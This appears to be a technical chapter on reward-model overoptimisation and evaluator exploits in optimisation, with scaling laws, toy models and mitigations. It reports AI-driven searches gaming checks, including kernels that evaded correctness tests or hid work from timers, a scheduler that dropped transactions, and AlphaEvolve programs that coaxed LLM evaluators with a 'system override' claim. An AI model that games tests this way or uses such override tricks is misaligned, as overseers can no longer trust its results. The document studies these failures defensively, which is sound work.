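How far a method moves in KL is also a poor guide to how much the proxy will overestimate the true result. Wahi constructs a case in which a method that moves only 0.013 nats reaches a larger overestimate than one that moves 0.28, because the first moves directly towards the proxy's error and the second moves away from it. A language model can also increase its KL by rephrasing its answers in ways that affect neither the proxy nor the true objective. KL can track the progress of one method, but two methods with equal KL may therefore have optimised the proxy by very different amounts.

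### The experiments of 2022

Gao and colleagues measured overoptimisation using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because collecting enough human ratings to trace a whole curve would have been too expensive. They called this the gold reward model and treated its scores as the true objective. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, held back 10,000 pairs for validation, and trained smaller proxy reward models on the rest. They then optimised a language model against those proxies. Because the gold model could score any answer, they could measure the true objective throughout.

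They optimised in two ways, by best-of-N and by reinforcement learning, which changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In both cases, the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-N: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

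The constant α describes the early gains and β how quickly they disappear. For best-of-N, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL. With reinforcement learning the decline is slower, and the gain falls to zero at about 7.4 times the KL of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve using data up to 1,000 draws, then tested its predictions with up to 60,000. They had no theoretical derivation of either curve.

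Larger proxy models had a smaller β and could withstand more optimisation. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Four times as much new data clearly helped, while repeating the same data four times changed nothing. A larger language model gained less from optimisation because it started from a better level, but it peaked at nearly the same KL.

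Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain. The two methods' curves looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy scores, although reinforcement learning peaked somewhat higher.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the shortfall in the early gains mainly to regressional error and the later decline to extremal error. With independent normal errors alone, the gold score would have kept rising, so such errors can't fully explain the decline. The experiment can't show how far the gold model's scores differed from people's judgements. All the reward models came from the GPT-3 family and may have shared errors that a human judge would have noticed.

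*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that adjust a language model directly from preference data, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score, the curve had half the fitting error of a quadratic one. Correcting for answer length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse, so longer answers were only part of the problem.

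### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad and colleagues propose one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K the KL budget, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as:

√(min(log M, K))

The square root of K comes from the s√(2K) limit on the gain. The other part comes from the limited information in the comparisons. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and in the paper's simplified model the data contain no information about any other answer. If the answers' values are normally distributed, picking the best of 2M gains at most about s√(2 log 2M), even if the comparisons rank them perfectly. A KL budget far above log M therefore adds no further gain, and a budget below log M leaves some of the available gain unused.

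In best-of-N, the useful number of draws should grow with the number of comparisons, M, but the proofs leave open whether it grows in proportion to M or only to its square root. Extra data helps little in either case. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by about 40%, and doubling the data again adds less than 3%.

Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label answers, then trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on those labels. They sampled up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions and recorded the highest average gold score that each proxy reached at any N. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks and log M explained 99.0%, so this test barely distinguishes the two. When the labels were noisy, log M fitted slightly better. Results from the two larger proxies, trained on noise-free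 labels, supported √(log M) more clearly.

The experiment also added data through new questions with 300 comparisons each, so we can't tell whether the benefit came from more comparisons or more varied questions. The second search method reweighted sampled answers to imitate the ideal result of reinforcement learning, so the study did not repeat the 2022 training runs.

The new rule describes the height of the peak but not the decline after it. In the proofs, the proxy is the average true reward implied by the comparisons. With such a proxy, the expected true reward of any selected answer equals its expected proxy score, so harder optimisation can stop helping but can't do harm. Real reward models overestimate the answers that win, so the decline in Gao and colleagues' curves comes from badly calibrated proxies and not from limited data alone.

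### A model small enough to calculate

Wahi compares different searches in a model with only five possible outputs, so every average can be calculated exactly.

| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

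Proxy A is nearly right about the three common outputs and far too generous to the two rare ones. Proxy B is nearly right about everything except a, the most common output, which is worthless. Under proxy A, best-of-N gives these averages:

| Draws | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| 256 | 0.98 | 0.18 |
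| 4,096 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

With eight draws, the search usually finds output c and rarely draws e. Beyond about 87 draws, the selected output is worse on average than a random one, and with enough draws, the search almost always returns e.

Under proxy B, the true reward falls from the start, dropping from 0.31 to 0.18 with best-of-two and to 0.05 with best-of-four. The search can find the error without reaching unusual outputs, because half of all outputs contain it.

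Wahi applies two other searches to the same outputs. One, exponential tilting, multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(λ × proxy reward) and rescales the results to add up to one. The resulting distribution is the ideal solution for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, and a larger λ means a weaker penalty. Under proxy A, the true reward peaks at about 0.67, then falls to 0.40 at λ = 20, the largest value tried.

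The remaining search represents editing a prompt within a fixed budget. It can only shift probability along one chosen feature of the outputs, and only by a limited amount. It ends with a true reward of 0.60 under proxy A and 0.04 under proxy B, so a small budget gives no protection when a small shift is enough to reach the proxy's error.

The final true rewards under proxy A (0.10, 0.40 and 0.60) mostly reflect how far each search went, rather than how safe each method is. Tilting stops at a proxy reward of 0.923 with a true reward of 0.40, and best-of-51 has a true reward of 0.39 at the same proxy reward. The restricted search stops at a proxy reward of 0.79 with a true reward of 0.60, while best-of-nine has a true reward of 0.68 at that point. The restriction prevented a collapse, but it gave a worse true result than best-of-n for the same increase in the proxy.

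Wahi does not claim that real prompts behave like the restricted search, but a published prompt search shows a related failure. A language model judged the system's explanations, and one rewrite raised their pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

### Do limits on optimisation work?

A KL penalty subtracts β × KL from the average proxy score, so the search moves away from the starting distribution only where the average proxy score rises by more than the penalty. This assumes that the proxy is accurate near the starting distribution and gets worse with distance. The assumption fails for Proxy B and for heavy-tailed errors.

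Suppose a faulty output has a proxy score of 10,000, a probability of one in a million and an ordinary true value. Raising its probability to one in a thousand adds 10 points to the average proxy score. The resulting KL divergence from the starting model is only 0.006 nats, compared with 0.19 for best-of-two sampling. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high proxy rewards with almost no KL divergence from the starting model, but are no better than it.

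Independent light-tailed errors do much less damage under a KL penalty. Tilting multiplies probabilities by exp(λ × true value) × exp(λ × error), and when the error is independent of the true value, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of true values. The error increases the KL divergence, but for a given penalty the search finds candidates as good as it would with a perfect proxy. When the error is heavy-tailed, the average of the second factor is infinite, so this calculation no longer holds.

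In their experiments, Gao and colleagues found that the penalty acted only like early stopping. The gold score at any given KL divergence was the same with or without the penalty, although they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

A weak penalty may not stop a collapse. Sahoo and Shenk (2026, *Better Call Reward*) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to answer yes-or-no legal questions, using a proxy that counted citations, legal jargon and words. With the penalty strength β at 0.02, the proxy score rose steadily while accuracy fell from 50% to 7%. Most of the loss came from missing answers, because the model wrote until it reached its length limit. The share of replies with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 11%. They tried only one penalty strength, so a stronger penalty might have prevented the collapse, though perhaps only by preventing most of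 the learning too.

Early stopping can work with any search method, but it requires knowing when to stop, and the proxy score can keep rising after the true result has started to fall. The company in the first example could look for the stopping point by having people rate the winners at several values of N. It would need nearly 400 ratings at each setting for the difference between the true averages, 0.69 at ten draws and 0.65 at twenty, to equal two standard errors. It would also need new ratings for the setting that scored best, because a result chosen for being the highest tends to be too high (the winner's curse).

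*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can know in advance when further optimisation will start to make the true result worse, and that the optimisation of general-purpose AI therefore needs a principled limit. This is a real difficulty when there is no independent measure of the true objective, or when a single failure would be irreversible. Where people can check true results along the way, they can continue until the results get worse and then return to the best point. Gao and colleagues extrapolated their curve successfully, but they needed gold scores to fit it.

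*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* offers a stopping rule that uses only the proxy scores. The rule uses the distribution of these scores to estimate how likely further draws are to favour incorrect answers. It requires the scores of correct and incorrect answers to form two separate groups, with the correct group higher, so it does not cover the worst proxies, which score incorrect answers higher on average.

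Softened best-of-N draws several candidates and picks one at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to win. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes such regularised versions as a way to temper the pursuit of reward. They can be adjusted more finely than the number of draws, which must be whole, but softening doesn't necessarily raise the peak true average. If the company replaced best-of-N with exponential tilting, the usual target of softened selection, the true average would be at most 0.61, compared with 0.69 for best-of-10. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, while tilting also responds to how far the false promise's score exceeds the others.

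Capping the proxy score would help the company more. With a cap of 0.8, false promises would tie with clear drafts instead of beating them. If the company chose at random among the tied winners, it would get a clear draft 95% of the time, and the true average would approach 0.76 as it drew more drafts. But to set the cap, the company would have to know where the useful range of scores ends. Kwa and colleagues warn against caps where extreme results matter, as in share trading, because a capped score gives no incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses.

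An ensemble scores each output with several reward models and uses their average or lowest score. Averaging reduces errors that differ between the models. If half of the error variance is common to all of them, averaging five models reduces the total variance by 40%, and no number of models can reduce it by more than half. Taking the lowest score works well against errors that only some of the models make. If each of five models wrongly gives a false promise a high score 20% of the time, all five do so in only about 1 case in 3,000 when their errors are independent, but in 1 case in 5 when they all make the same errors. Aouad and colleagues cite a paper by Jacob Eisenstein and others whose title states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

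Pessimistic selection subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each score. If one draft scores 0.80 with a standard error of 0.05 and another scores 0.95 with a standard error of 0.25, subtracting one standard error leaves 0.75 and 0.70, so the method picks the first draft. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves bounds that favour this approach over best-of-N in a model with normally distributed features.

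The method works only if the scoring model's uncertainty is high wherever its scores are wrong. If the model predicts with low uncertainty that customers will love a refund, an answer that falsely promises one still gets the highest score. The penalty also lowers the scores of good answers unlike those in the training data, so the data have to cover the kind of answer the search should find.

None of these limits corrects the proxy's error. Collecting new human judgements on the search's current top-scoring outputs and retraining the reward model corrects the proxy where the search has been exploiting it. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same total distance d into k stages, with a new reward model for each, would add βd log k to the final gold score. They did not test this calculation, which assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add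 up.

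## How do searches exploit faults in simulators, scoring programs and learned models?

People usually correct a proxy after a search has exploited a fault in it, because they rarely know about the fault beforehand. In a simulator or a scoring program, the fault may be a single mistake in the code.

Suppose a mistake in the robot simulator gives an absurdly long distance to one controller in 10,000. An engineer who tests the simulator on 100 random controllers has a 1% chance of seeing the mistake, while a search that scores 8,000 controllers has a 55% chance. One such controller is enough, because it gets the highest score, so the search keeps it, copies it and tests small changes to the copies. Some of these changes exploit the mistake more fully. After a few rounds, most of the population may depend on it.

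A search can also reach a fault gradually. If the simulator pushes a foot upwards whenever it sinks into the floor, a controller that stamps a little harder gains a little speed, so selection favours harder and harder stamping.

### Early cases

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of unexpected results from evolutionary searches. In many of them, the search exploited a fault. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. A good controller had to stop the aircraft quickly while keeping the forces on it low. The search found controllers with nearly perfect scores almost at once. Some of them created forces too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded the landing as perfectly gentle.

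GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving their code, scores each program by the number of tests it passes. Researchers gave it a faulty sorting program and tests that checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed the tests because it contained nothing out of order. In another experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched a set of target files. One program deleted the files, after which the scoring code gave every program in the population a perfect score.

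Correcting one fault in a score can leave another in place. Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, and first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some runs produced tall towers that did not move. He then scored them by how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. The search produced a creature with a heavy head on a long pole, which toppled over and swung its foot into the air, and scores improved almost tenfold.

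These accounts can't tell us how common such exploits are, since Lehman and colleagues chose the best stories from 90 submissions.

### A scheduler that skipped 99 transactions out of 100

In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues at IBM (2026) describe a case with enough data to estimate how much searching it took to find the fault. They compared three strategies for program search, all using gpt-5-mini to write the programs. OpenEvolve keeps several separate populations and an archive, EvoX also evolves its rule for selecting programs, and AdaEvolve adapts its search as it runs.

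They tested the strategies on five tasks:

- PRISM schedules the work of servers that run language models.
- Cloudcast plans cheap ways to send the same data to many places.
- Transaction scheduling arranges database operations so that they finish sooner.
- Circle packing fits circles into a square.
- The Heilbronn problem places points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle between any three of them is as large as possible.

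Each strategy had 40 independent runs, or seeds, of 200 iterations on each task. Studies of this kind usually report one to three seeds.

In a transaction scheduling task, the score was 1,000,000/(1 + makespan), where the makespan is the time the schedule takes. The best AdaEvolve program scored 21,277, about four times the best earlier result, by scheduling only one of the 100 transactions in each workload. This reduced the makespan across three workloads to 46. The evaluator missed the fault because it checked that no transaction appeared twice, but not that all 100 were included.

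The best OpenEvolve program exploited the same fault to a lesser extent. It dropped about 45 transactions from one workload, completed the other two and scored 4,973. Among the best programs from the three strategies, only EvoX's scheduled all 300 transactions, and it scored 4,386.

Two of AdaEvolve's 40 seeds produced the one-transaction program. If each seed has a 5% chance of doing so, a study with one seed would usually miss the fault, a study with three would find it 14% of the time, and a study with 40 would find it 87% of the time. More searching therefore made the evaluator's score a less reliable measure of scheduling, but it also exposed the fault.

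### Rankings with and without the exploit

Oved and colleagues used the recorded runs to calculate the expected best score for any number of seeds k. If M₁ to M₄₀ are the scores of the 40 seeds in ascending order, the expected best of k seeds drawn at random from them is:

expected best = Σⱼ Mⱼ · C(j − 1, k − 1)/C(40, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that seed j is the best of the k chosen. For one seed, the formula gives the average of all 40 scores, and for 40 seeds it gives the highest. The table shows both after 200 iterations, with Cloudcast scores in thousandths and Heilbronn scores in hundredths.

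| Task | Seeds | EvoX | OpenEvolve | AdaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudcast | 1 | 1.19 | 1.33 | 1.50 |
| Cloudcast | 40 | 1.82 | 1.52 | 1.59 |
| Heilbronn | 1 | 2.955 | 2.931 | 3.039 |
| Heilbronn | 40 | 3.523 | 3.388 | 3.498 |
| PRISM | 1 | 26.254 | 26.240 | 26.285 |
| PRISM | 40 | 26.256 | 26.256 | 26.788 |
| Circle packing | 1 | 2.6141 | 2.5472 | 2.6137 |
| Circle packing | 40 | 2.6360 | 2.6234 | 2.6358 |
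| Transaction scheduling | 1 | 4,255 | 4,229 | 4,766 |
| Transaction scheduling | 40 | 4,386 | 4,973 | 21,277 |

Oved and colleagues kept every program that the official evaluator accepted, so the exploit affects the last two rows. AdaEvolve's apparent lead at scheduling, even with one seed, may be due to the two faulty seeds in its average. If both scored 21,277, the other 38 averaged about 3,900, which would put AdaEvolve last. OpenEvolve's rise from third place to second is also suspect because its best program left out part of the workload.

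The leading strategy also changes between one seed and 40 seeds on Cloudcast and Heilbronn, where the study reports no exploit. EvoX moves from last to first on Cloudcast and from second to first on Heilbronn. The leading strategy stays the same on PRISM and circle packing.

Even without any fault, the ranking of strategies can change with the number of seeds, because the best of many scores depends on how much the scores vary. Suppose one strategy's scores are normally distributed with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, and another's with a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 2. With one seed, the first strategy scores higher on average. With 40 seeds, the best score averages 12.2 for the first strategy and 13.3 for the second.

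The ranking at 40 seeds is less certain than it looks in the table, because each score comes from the single best seed. Another 40 seeds could produce a different winner. EvoX's lead of 14% on Cloudcast is more convincing than its lead of 0.7% on Heilbronn. Oved and colleagues also calculated how often smaller budgets give the wrong ranking, but they treated the ranking at the full budget as correct, so the calculation can't test that ranking.

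They recommend choosing the number of seeds and iterations separately for each task and strategy. With a tenth of the full budget on PRISM, EvoX did best with four seeds of 196 iterations each, and OpenEvolve with 36 seeds of 22 iterations each. The choice hardly mattered for EvoX, since 40 full-length seeds raised its expected score by only 0.002. In transaction scheduling, AdaEvolve's score stopped improving after 40 iterations. That number probably reflects how early it found the exploit, not how long a search for real schedulers should run.

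### GPU programs that only looked fast

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that uses language models and evolutionary search to write CUDA kernels, which are small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs). The system started from code for PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and tried to make each operation faster. Sakana AI reported speed-ups of up to 381 times for one operation and 147 times for another. The median over 250 tasks was 1.34 times.

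Outside researchers could not reproduce the speed-ups that Sakana AI claimed for its AI CUDA Engineer. The company then acknowledged in a statement that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code and had avoided the correctness check in a number of cases (quoted in an update to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025).

*Kevin* (2025), a paper on training language models to write kernels, describes a memory fault of the same kind in KernelBench, a standard set of 250 such tasks. The evaluation code first ran the original PyTorch operation, which left the right answer in memory. It then gave the tested kernel the same memory for its output. A kernel that calculated only part of the answer still passed, because the rest was already there. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists kernels that do nothing among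 the common exploits. *Kevin* corrected the fault by running the tested kernel before the original operation.

Sakana AI's researchers later published a stricter evaluation, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They ran a new version of their system on 200 KernelBench tasks. The average speed-up was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times when they excluded tasks with known loopholes. Some kernels had shown false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. Because these were new runs, we can't use them to work out how much of the February results was real.

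Lange and colleagues also built a benchmark that tests each kernel with several inputs and starting states and measures its running time in more than one way. Their system achieved speed-ups of up to 2.5 times on this benchmark for forward calculations, which produce a neural network's output.

Faults in timing code can inflate a program's measured speed even when its answers are correct. In *CUDA-L1* (2025), a system trained by reinforcement learning wrote kernels that opened extra streams, which are separate queues of work on the GPU. The timer did not measure these streams properly, so the evaluation reported an 18-fold speed-up when the calculation was no faster.

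*SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a newer kernel benchmark, gives an idea of how common such exploits are. Its runtime checks, together with a language model that read the code, rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total. The most frequent exploits were:

| Exploit | Share of submissions |
|---|---|
| Calculating with less precise numbers than the task required | 6.4% |
| Replacing the timing function with one that reports shorter times | 3.3% |
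| Moving work to a stream that the timer doesn't measure | 2.5% |
| Storing the answer during the correctness check and reusing it during timing | 1.6% |

The true rate could be higher, because these figures include only the exploits that the checks detected.

### Loopholes in mathematical searches

Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit positivity checks that tested a function at only some points. For example, −sin²(10πx) is zero at every multiple of 0.1 and negative everywhere else, so a program that checks only those multiples would accept it as never negative.

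Language models were less reliable evaluators than ordinary code. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that had to identify a hidden mathematical function. A program could calculate the function at a point or question a cheap language model that had access to the formula. The model had instructions not to reveal the formula, but certain questions led it to do so. Soon the best programs were the ones that obtained the formula this way most quickly. The researchers closed this loophole by allowing only yes-or-no answers, but the model often answered difficult questions wrongly, which made the scores noisy.

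Another experiment used a logic puzzle with three guards, who lie or tell the truth according to set rules. A program could ask two questions before choosing one of three doors, which hid prizes of $0, $100 and $110. AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that would win $110 every time if the guards followed their rules. But the evaluator used cheap language models as the guards, and they misunderstood the complicated questions, so this correct strategy earned only $83 on average. Simpler wording raised the average to $94. Later programs earned the full $110 by telling the guards that a system override required them to answer truthfully.

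A search can also exploit the choice of test cases. One task, from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, was to find the fewest rectangular tiles that cover an n × n grid while leaving exactly one square free in each row and column. Although the instructions called for a method that works for every n, the evaluator tested only values of n that are perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal for all perfect squares, but one of them performed inconsistently on other values of n.

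Scoring programs can prevent some exploits by counting only what they can prove is valid. Georgiev and colleagues searched for the largest solid object that can move along a corridor with two turns in different planes. Their evaluator divided the object into small cells and counted only those it could prove stayed inside the corridor throughout the movement. The best object scored at least 1.81 by this method, and they estimate its true volume at 1.84. The score may underestimate a good object's volume, but the search can't increase it by letting the object pass through a wall.

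### Fitted models outside their data

Measuring a new molecule, protein or material can take days of laboratory work. Researchers therefore often fit a surrogate model to existing measurements, search for designs with the highest predicted values, and make only the best few. If the search uses no new measurements, the approach is called offline model-based optimisation. Even without programming mistakes, a surrogate can be badly wrong about designs unlike those in its data.

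Suppose the strength of a material is 6x − x², where x is the percentage of an additive. Researchers have measured samples with 0% to 2% and fitted the straight line 4x + 0.67. Within that range the line is never wrong by more than 0.67. A search that may use up to 6% will choose 6%, because the line always rises. The predicted strength there is 24.7, but the true strength is zero. The best material has 3% and a strength of 9, and the researchers have already made one with a strength of 8.

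With more variables, data can cover only a tiny part of the possible designs. Green fluorescent protein, which biologists use to make cells glow, is a chain of 238 amino acids. It has 4,522 variants with one amino acid changed, about 10 million with two changes and about 15 billion with three. Even tens of thousands of measurements leave almost all of these variants untested. A search over a model's predictions for so many variants will tend to pick designs whose values the model overestimates, as the winner's curse implies.

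Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Janus*, show a search exploiting a learned model's errors, using published measurements of a protein's brightness. They trained a surrogate model on variants close to the natural protein, then used it to search more widely. As the selected variants moved away from the training data, their predicted score rose to about 5.6 while their measured brightness fell to about 2.9.

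Conservative objective models, which Brandon Trabucco, Aviral Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2021, change how the surrogate is trained. During training, the method starts from measured designs and follows the surrogate's predictions uphill for a fixed number of steps. It then adds a penalty for high predictions at the points it reaches:

loss = average squared error on the data + α · (average prediction at the points reached − average prediction on the data)

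The penalty lowers predictions where the search is likely to go, while the squared error keeps them accurate at measured designs. A flexible model trained this way might predict that strength falls above 2%. The search would then stop near 2%, with a true strength of about 8 instead of zero, but it would miss the better material at 3%. A small α lets the search exploit more of the model's errors, and a large one keeps it close to designs that researchers already know. Without new measurements, researchers can't directly test which α works best.

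Another approach restricts which designs the search can propose. David Brookes, Hahnbeom Park and Jennifer Listgarten described a method in 2019 called conditioning by adaptive sampling. It first trains a generative model to produce designs like those in the data. It then aims to sample from:

new probability of a design ∝ original probability · predicted chance that it exceeds the target

The method approaches this distribution in rounds, raising the target as it goes. In each round it draws designs from the current model, gives each one a weight and refits the model to the weighted designs. A design's weight includes its original probability divided by its current one, so designs that the search has made much more common receive less weight.

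The predicted chance of exceeding the target can't be above 100%, which limits the effect of a faulty prediction. Suppose the surrogate badly overrates one in a million designs from the original distribution, and 1% truly exceed the target. Then at most about one proposal in 10,000 will be faulty. But if the target is so high that only one design in a million truly exceeds it, half the proposals may be faulty. Like KL limits on language models, this cap protects less the further the search is pushed.

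Comparing such methods is difficult because most new designs have not been measured. For some of its tasks, Design-Bench, a collection published in 2022, scores designs with a second fitted model. If this model overrates the same unusual designs as the model that guided the search, an exploit will count as a success.

### Revising the surrogate during the search

Taking new measurements during the search removes the need to rely on the original data alone. Janus, the system that Liu and colleagues built, searches for programs that solve engineering problems. It also has a language model write the surrogates, as short programs with equations and conditions suited to the problem. The system works as follows:

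1. The language model writes new candidate programs, starting from ones that have passed a real evaluation.
2. Several surrogates score each candidate, which then waits in a pool.
3. At regular intervals, Janus sends a promising candidate from the pool for real evaluation. It favours high predicted scores, but also gives credit for uncertainty and novelty.
4. Only a candidate with a valid real result can become a parent or replace the incumbent.
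5. The language model writes new surrogates, and Janus fits them to the real results so far and keeps those that best identify the top candidates.

Janus adjusts the credit of each surrogate separately for different kinds of program:

credit = (1 − w) · score on past results + w · record of its recent recommendations

The weight w is n/(n + κ), where n is the number of recommended candidates that have had a real evaluation and κ is a constant. The two parts count equally when n equals κ. This record contains only candidates that the surrogates recommended, so if they all underrated a good program, it would be left out and their error would not be corrected. Janus therefore also sends some new programs for real evaluation without ranking them first.

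Liu and colleagues compared Janus with a similar search that used no surrogates. The table shows how many real evaluations each needed to reach 99% of the final improvement made by the search without surrogates.

| Task | Without surrogates | Janus |
|---|---|---|
| Fast charging of batteries | 82 | 32 |
| Managing network queues | 222 | 100 |
| Optical device that separates wavelengths | 48 | 40 |
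| Controlling a chemical reactor | 15 | 3 |
| Delivering perishable goods | 29 | 5 |

The average saving was 59.1%. Each method had only three runs per task, and the two largest percentage savings amount to 12 and 24 evaluations. In four of the five tasks, a standard surrogate that compared programs by code similarity did worse than using no surrogate.

Revising the surrogates also seems to matter. When Janus kept its original surrogates on the optical task, the average final improvement over the starting program fell from 656% to 430%, though results varied widely between runs (standard deviations of 120 and 77 percentage points). On the network task, the improvement fell from 6.0% to 5.2%.

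The "real" evaluations in these tests were computer simulations. Janus can prevent a surrogate's mistake from deciding which program wins, but it would accept a program that exploits a fault in the battery simulator, and only a test on a physical battery would reveal the exploit.

### Faults that a second check would catch

A second check is useful only if it doesn't contain the same fault as the first. The following checks use the cases above:

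| Fault | Would expose it | Would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing transactions | Counting the transactions | Running the same evaluator on new workloads |
| Answer already in memory | Running the tested kernel first | Repeating the test in the same order |
| Work hidden from the timer | Timing until all streams have finished | Comparing the outputs |
| Function negative between test points | A proof that covers the gaps | Another program that checks the same points |
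| Method fitted to perfect squares | Testing other values of n | Testing more perfect squares |
| Surrogate wrong far from its data | A real measurement | A similar model fitted to the same data |

Physical limits provide an easy check on extreme results. If a GPU can read at most 3 terabytes per second and a task requires it to read 3 gigabytes, no correct kernel can finish in less than a millisecond, so a reported time of 0.1 milliseconds must be wrong. But the check misses smaller false gains that are still physically possible, such as those from using less precise numbers.

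Independent programs will also miss a requirement that nobody wrote down. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolutionary search that designed an optical system twice as good as earlier solutions. The design met every formal specification, but one lens was more than 20 metres thick. A second program based on the same specification would have accepted this design, although any lens maker would have rejected it immediately.

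A check can also stop working when the search favours candidates that evade it. Charles Ofria studied digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. He tested each mutant separately and removed those that copied themselves faster than their parents. Copying speeds eventually rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs.

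Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. Organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up copying. One that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. Ten separate tests would have reduced that chance to about one in 1,000, although organisms that performed the tasks more rarely could still have passed. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds in the normal environment and removing any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

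An engineer who adds a second check to the score therefore still needs another that the search never uses. She can reserve a slow or expensive test, such as a run on the real robot, for the few candidates she might use. If they fail, she should correct the evaluator and rescore the earlier candidates, because others in the population may have inherited the same exploit.

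## Which assumptions about search fail in high dimensions?

Most intuitions about search come from pictures with two or three parameters, but a neural network that controls a robot can easily have 10,000. The number of parameters, d, is the dimension of the search space. Several common assumptions fail when d is that large, although rescaling a single setting sometimes fixes the problem.

### Samples lie on a shell, not near the centre

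When an evolution strategy perturbs many parameters, few samples lie close to the centre, even though the most likely change to each parameter is zero. With perturbation scale σ, the share of samples within σ of the centre falls from 68% with one parameter to about one in 5,800 with ten.

The samples are still densest at the centre, but there is very little space there. Halving the radius of a ball in d dimensions divides its volume by 2ᵈ. A sample's squared distance from the centre is the sum of d squared changes. This sum averages dσ², with a standard deviation of σ²√(2d). Taking the square root gives, for large d:

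distance from the centre ≈ σ√d, with a standard deviation of about 0.7σ

The scatter of 0.7σ does not grow with d. If σ is 0.1, samples lie about 1 unit from the centre with 100 parameters, 10 units with 10,000 and 100 units with a million, and the scatter is 0.07 in each case.

An evolution strategy therefore scores only points on a shell around its current parameters, so the parameters themselves can be far better than every candidate it has just tested.

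The engineer has to reduce σ in proportion to 1/√d to keep the shell at the same radius as d grows. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) prove in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* that if σ shrinks faster than this, the average update approaches the ordinary gradient for a broad class of functions. This is because the shell then contracts, and a smooth function is nearly linear over a small enough region. They also identify a regime in which the update diverges.

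The directions from the centre to any two random samples are also nearly perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between them has a standard deviation of 1/√d, or 0.01 with 10,000 parameters, so averaging the samples cancels most of their sideways movement. In the example with σ at 0.1, each sample lies 10 units from the centre, but the average of 100 samples lies 1 unit away.

### A random step rarely helps unless it is short

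Suppose the current point lies at distance R from the optimum, and any point closer to the optimum scores better. A step of length L, at an angle φ to the right direction, changes the squared distance to:

R² + L² − 2RL · cos φ

A step of length L, taken at distance R from the optimum, gets closer to it only if cos φ exceeds L/(2R), where φ is the angle between the step and the direction to the optimum. For a step of 0.1R, the cosine must exceed 0.05. With two parameters, 48% of random directions meet this condition. When the number of parameters d is large, the cosine is roughly normal with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√d, so 0.05 is half a standard deviation above the mean with 100 parameters and five with 10,000.

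| Parameters | Chance that a step of 0.1R helps | Best step length | Evaluations to halve the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31% | 0.12R | 340 |
| 1,000 | 6% | 0.039R | 3,400 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10 million | 0.012R | 34,000 |

The last two columns come from choosing the best step for hill climbing without noise. If L is sR/√d and Z is a standard normal number, a step reduces the distance by about (R/d)(sZ − s²/2). Hill climbing keeps the step only when this is positive. The average gain per evaluation is largest when s is about 1.22, where it equals 0.2R/d. About 27% of steps then succeed, however many parameters there are.

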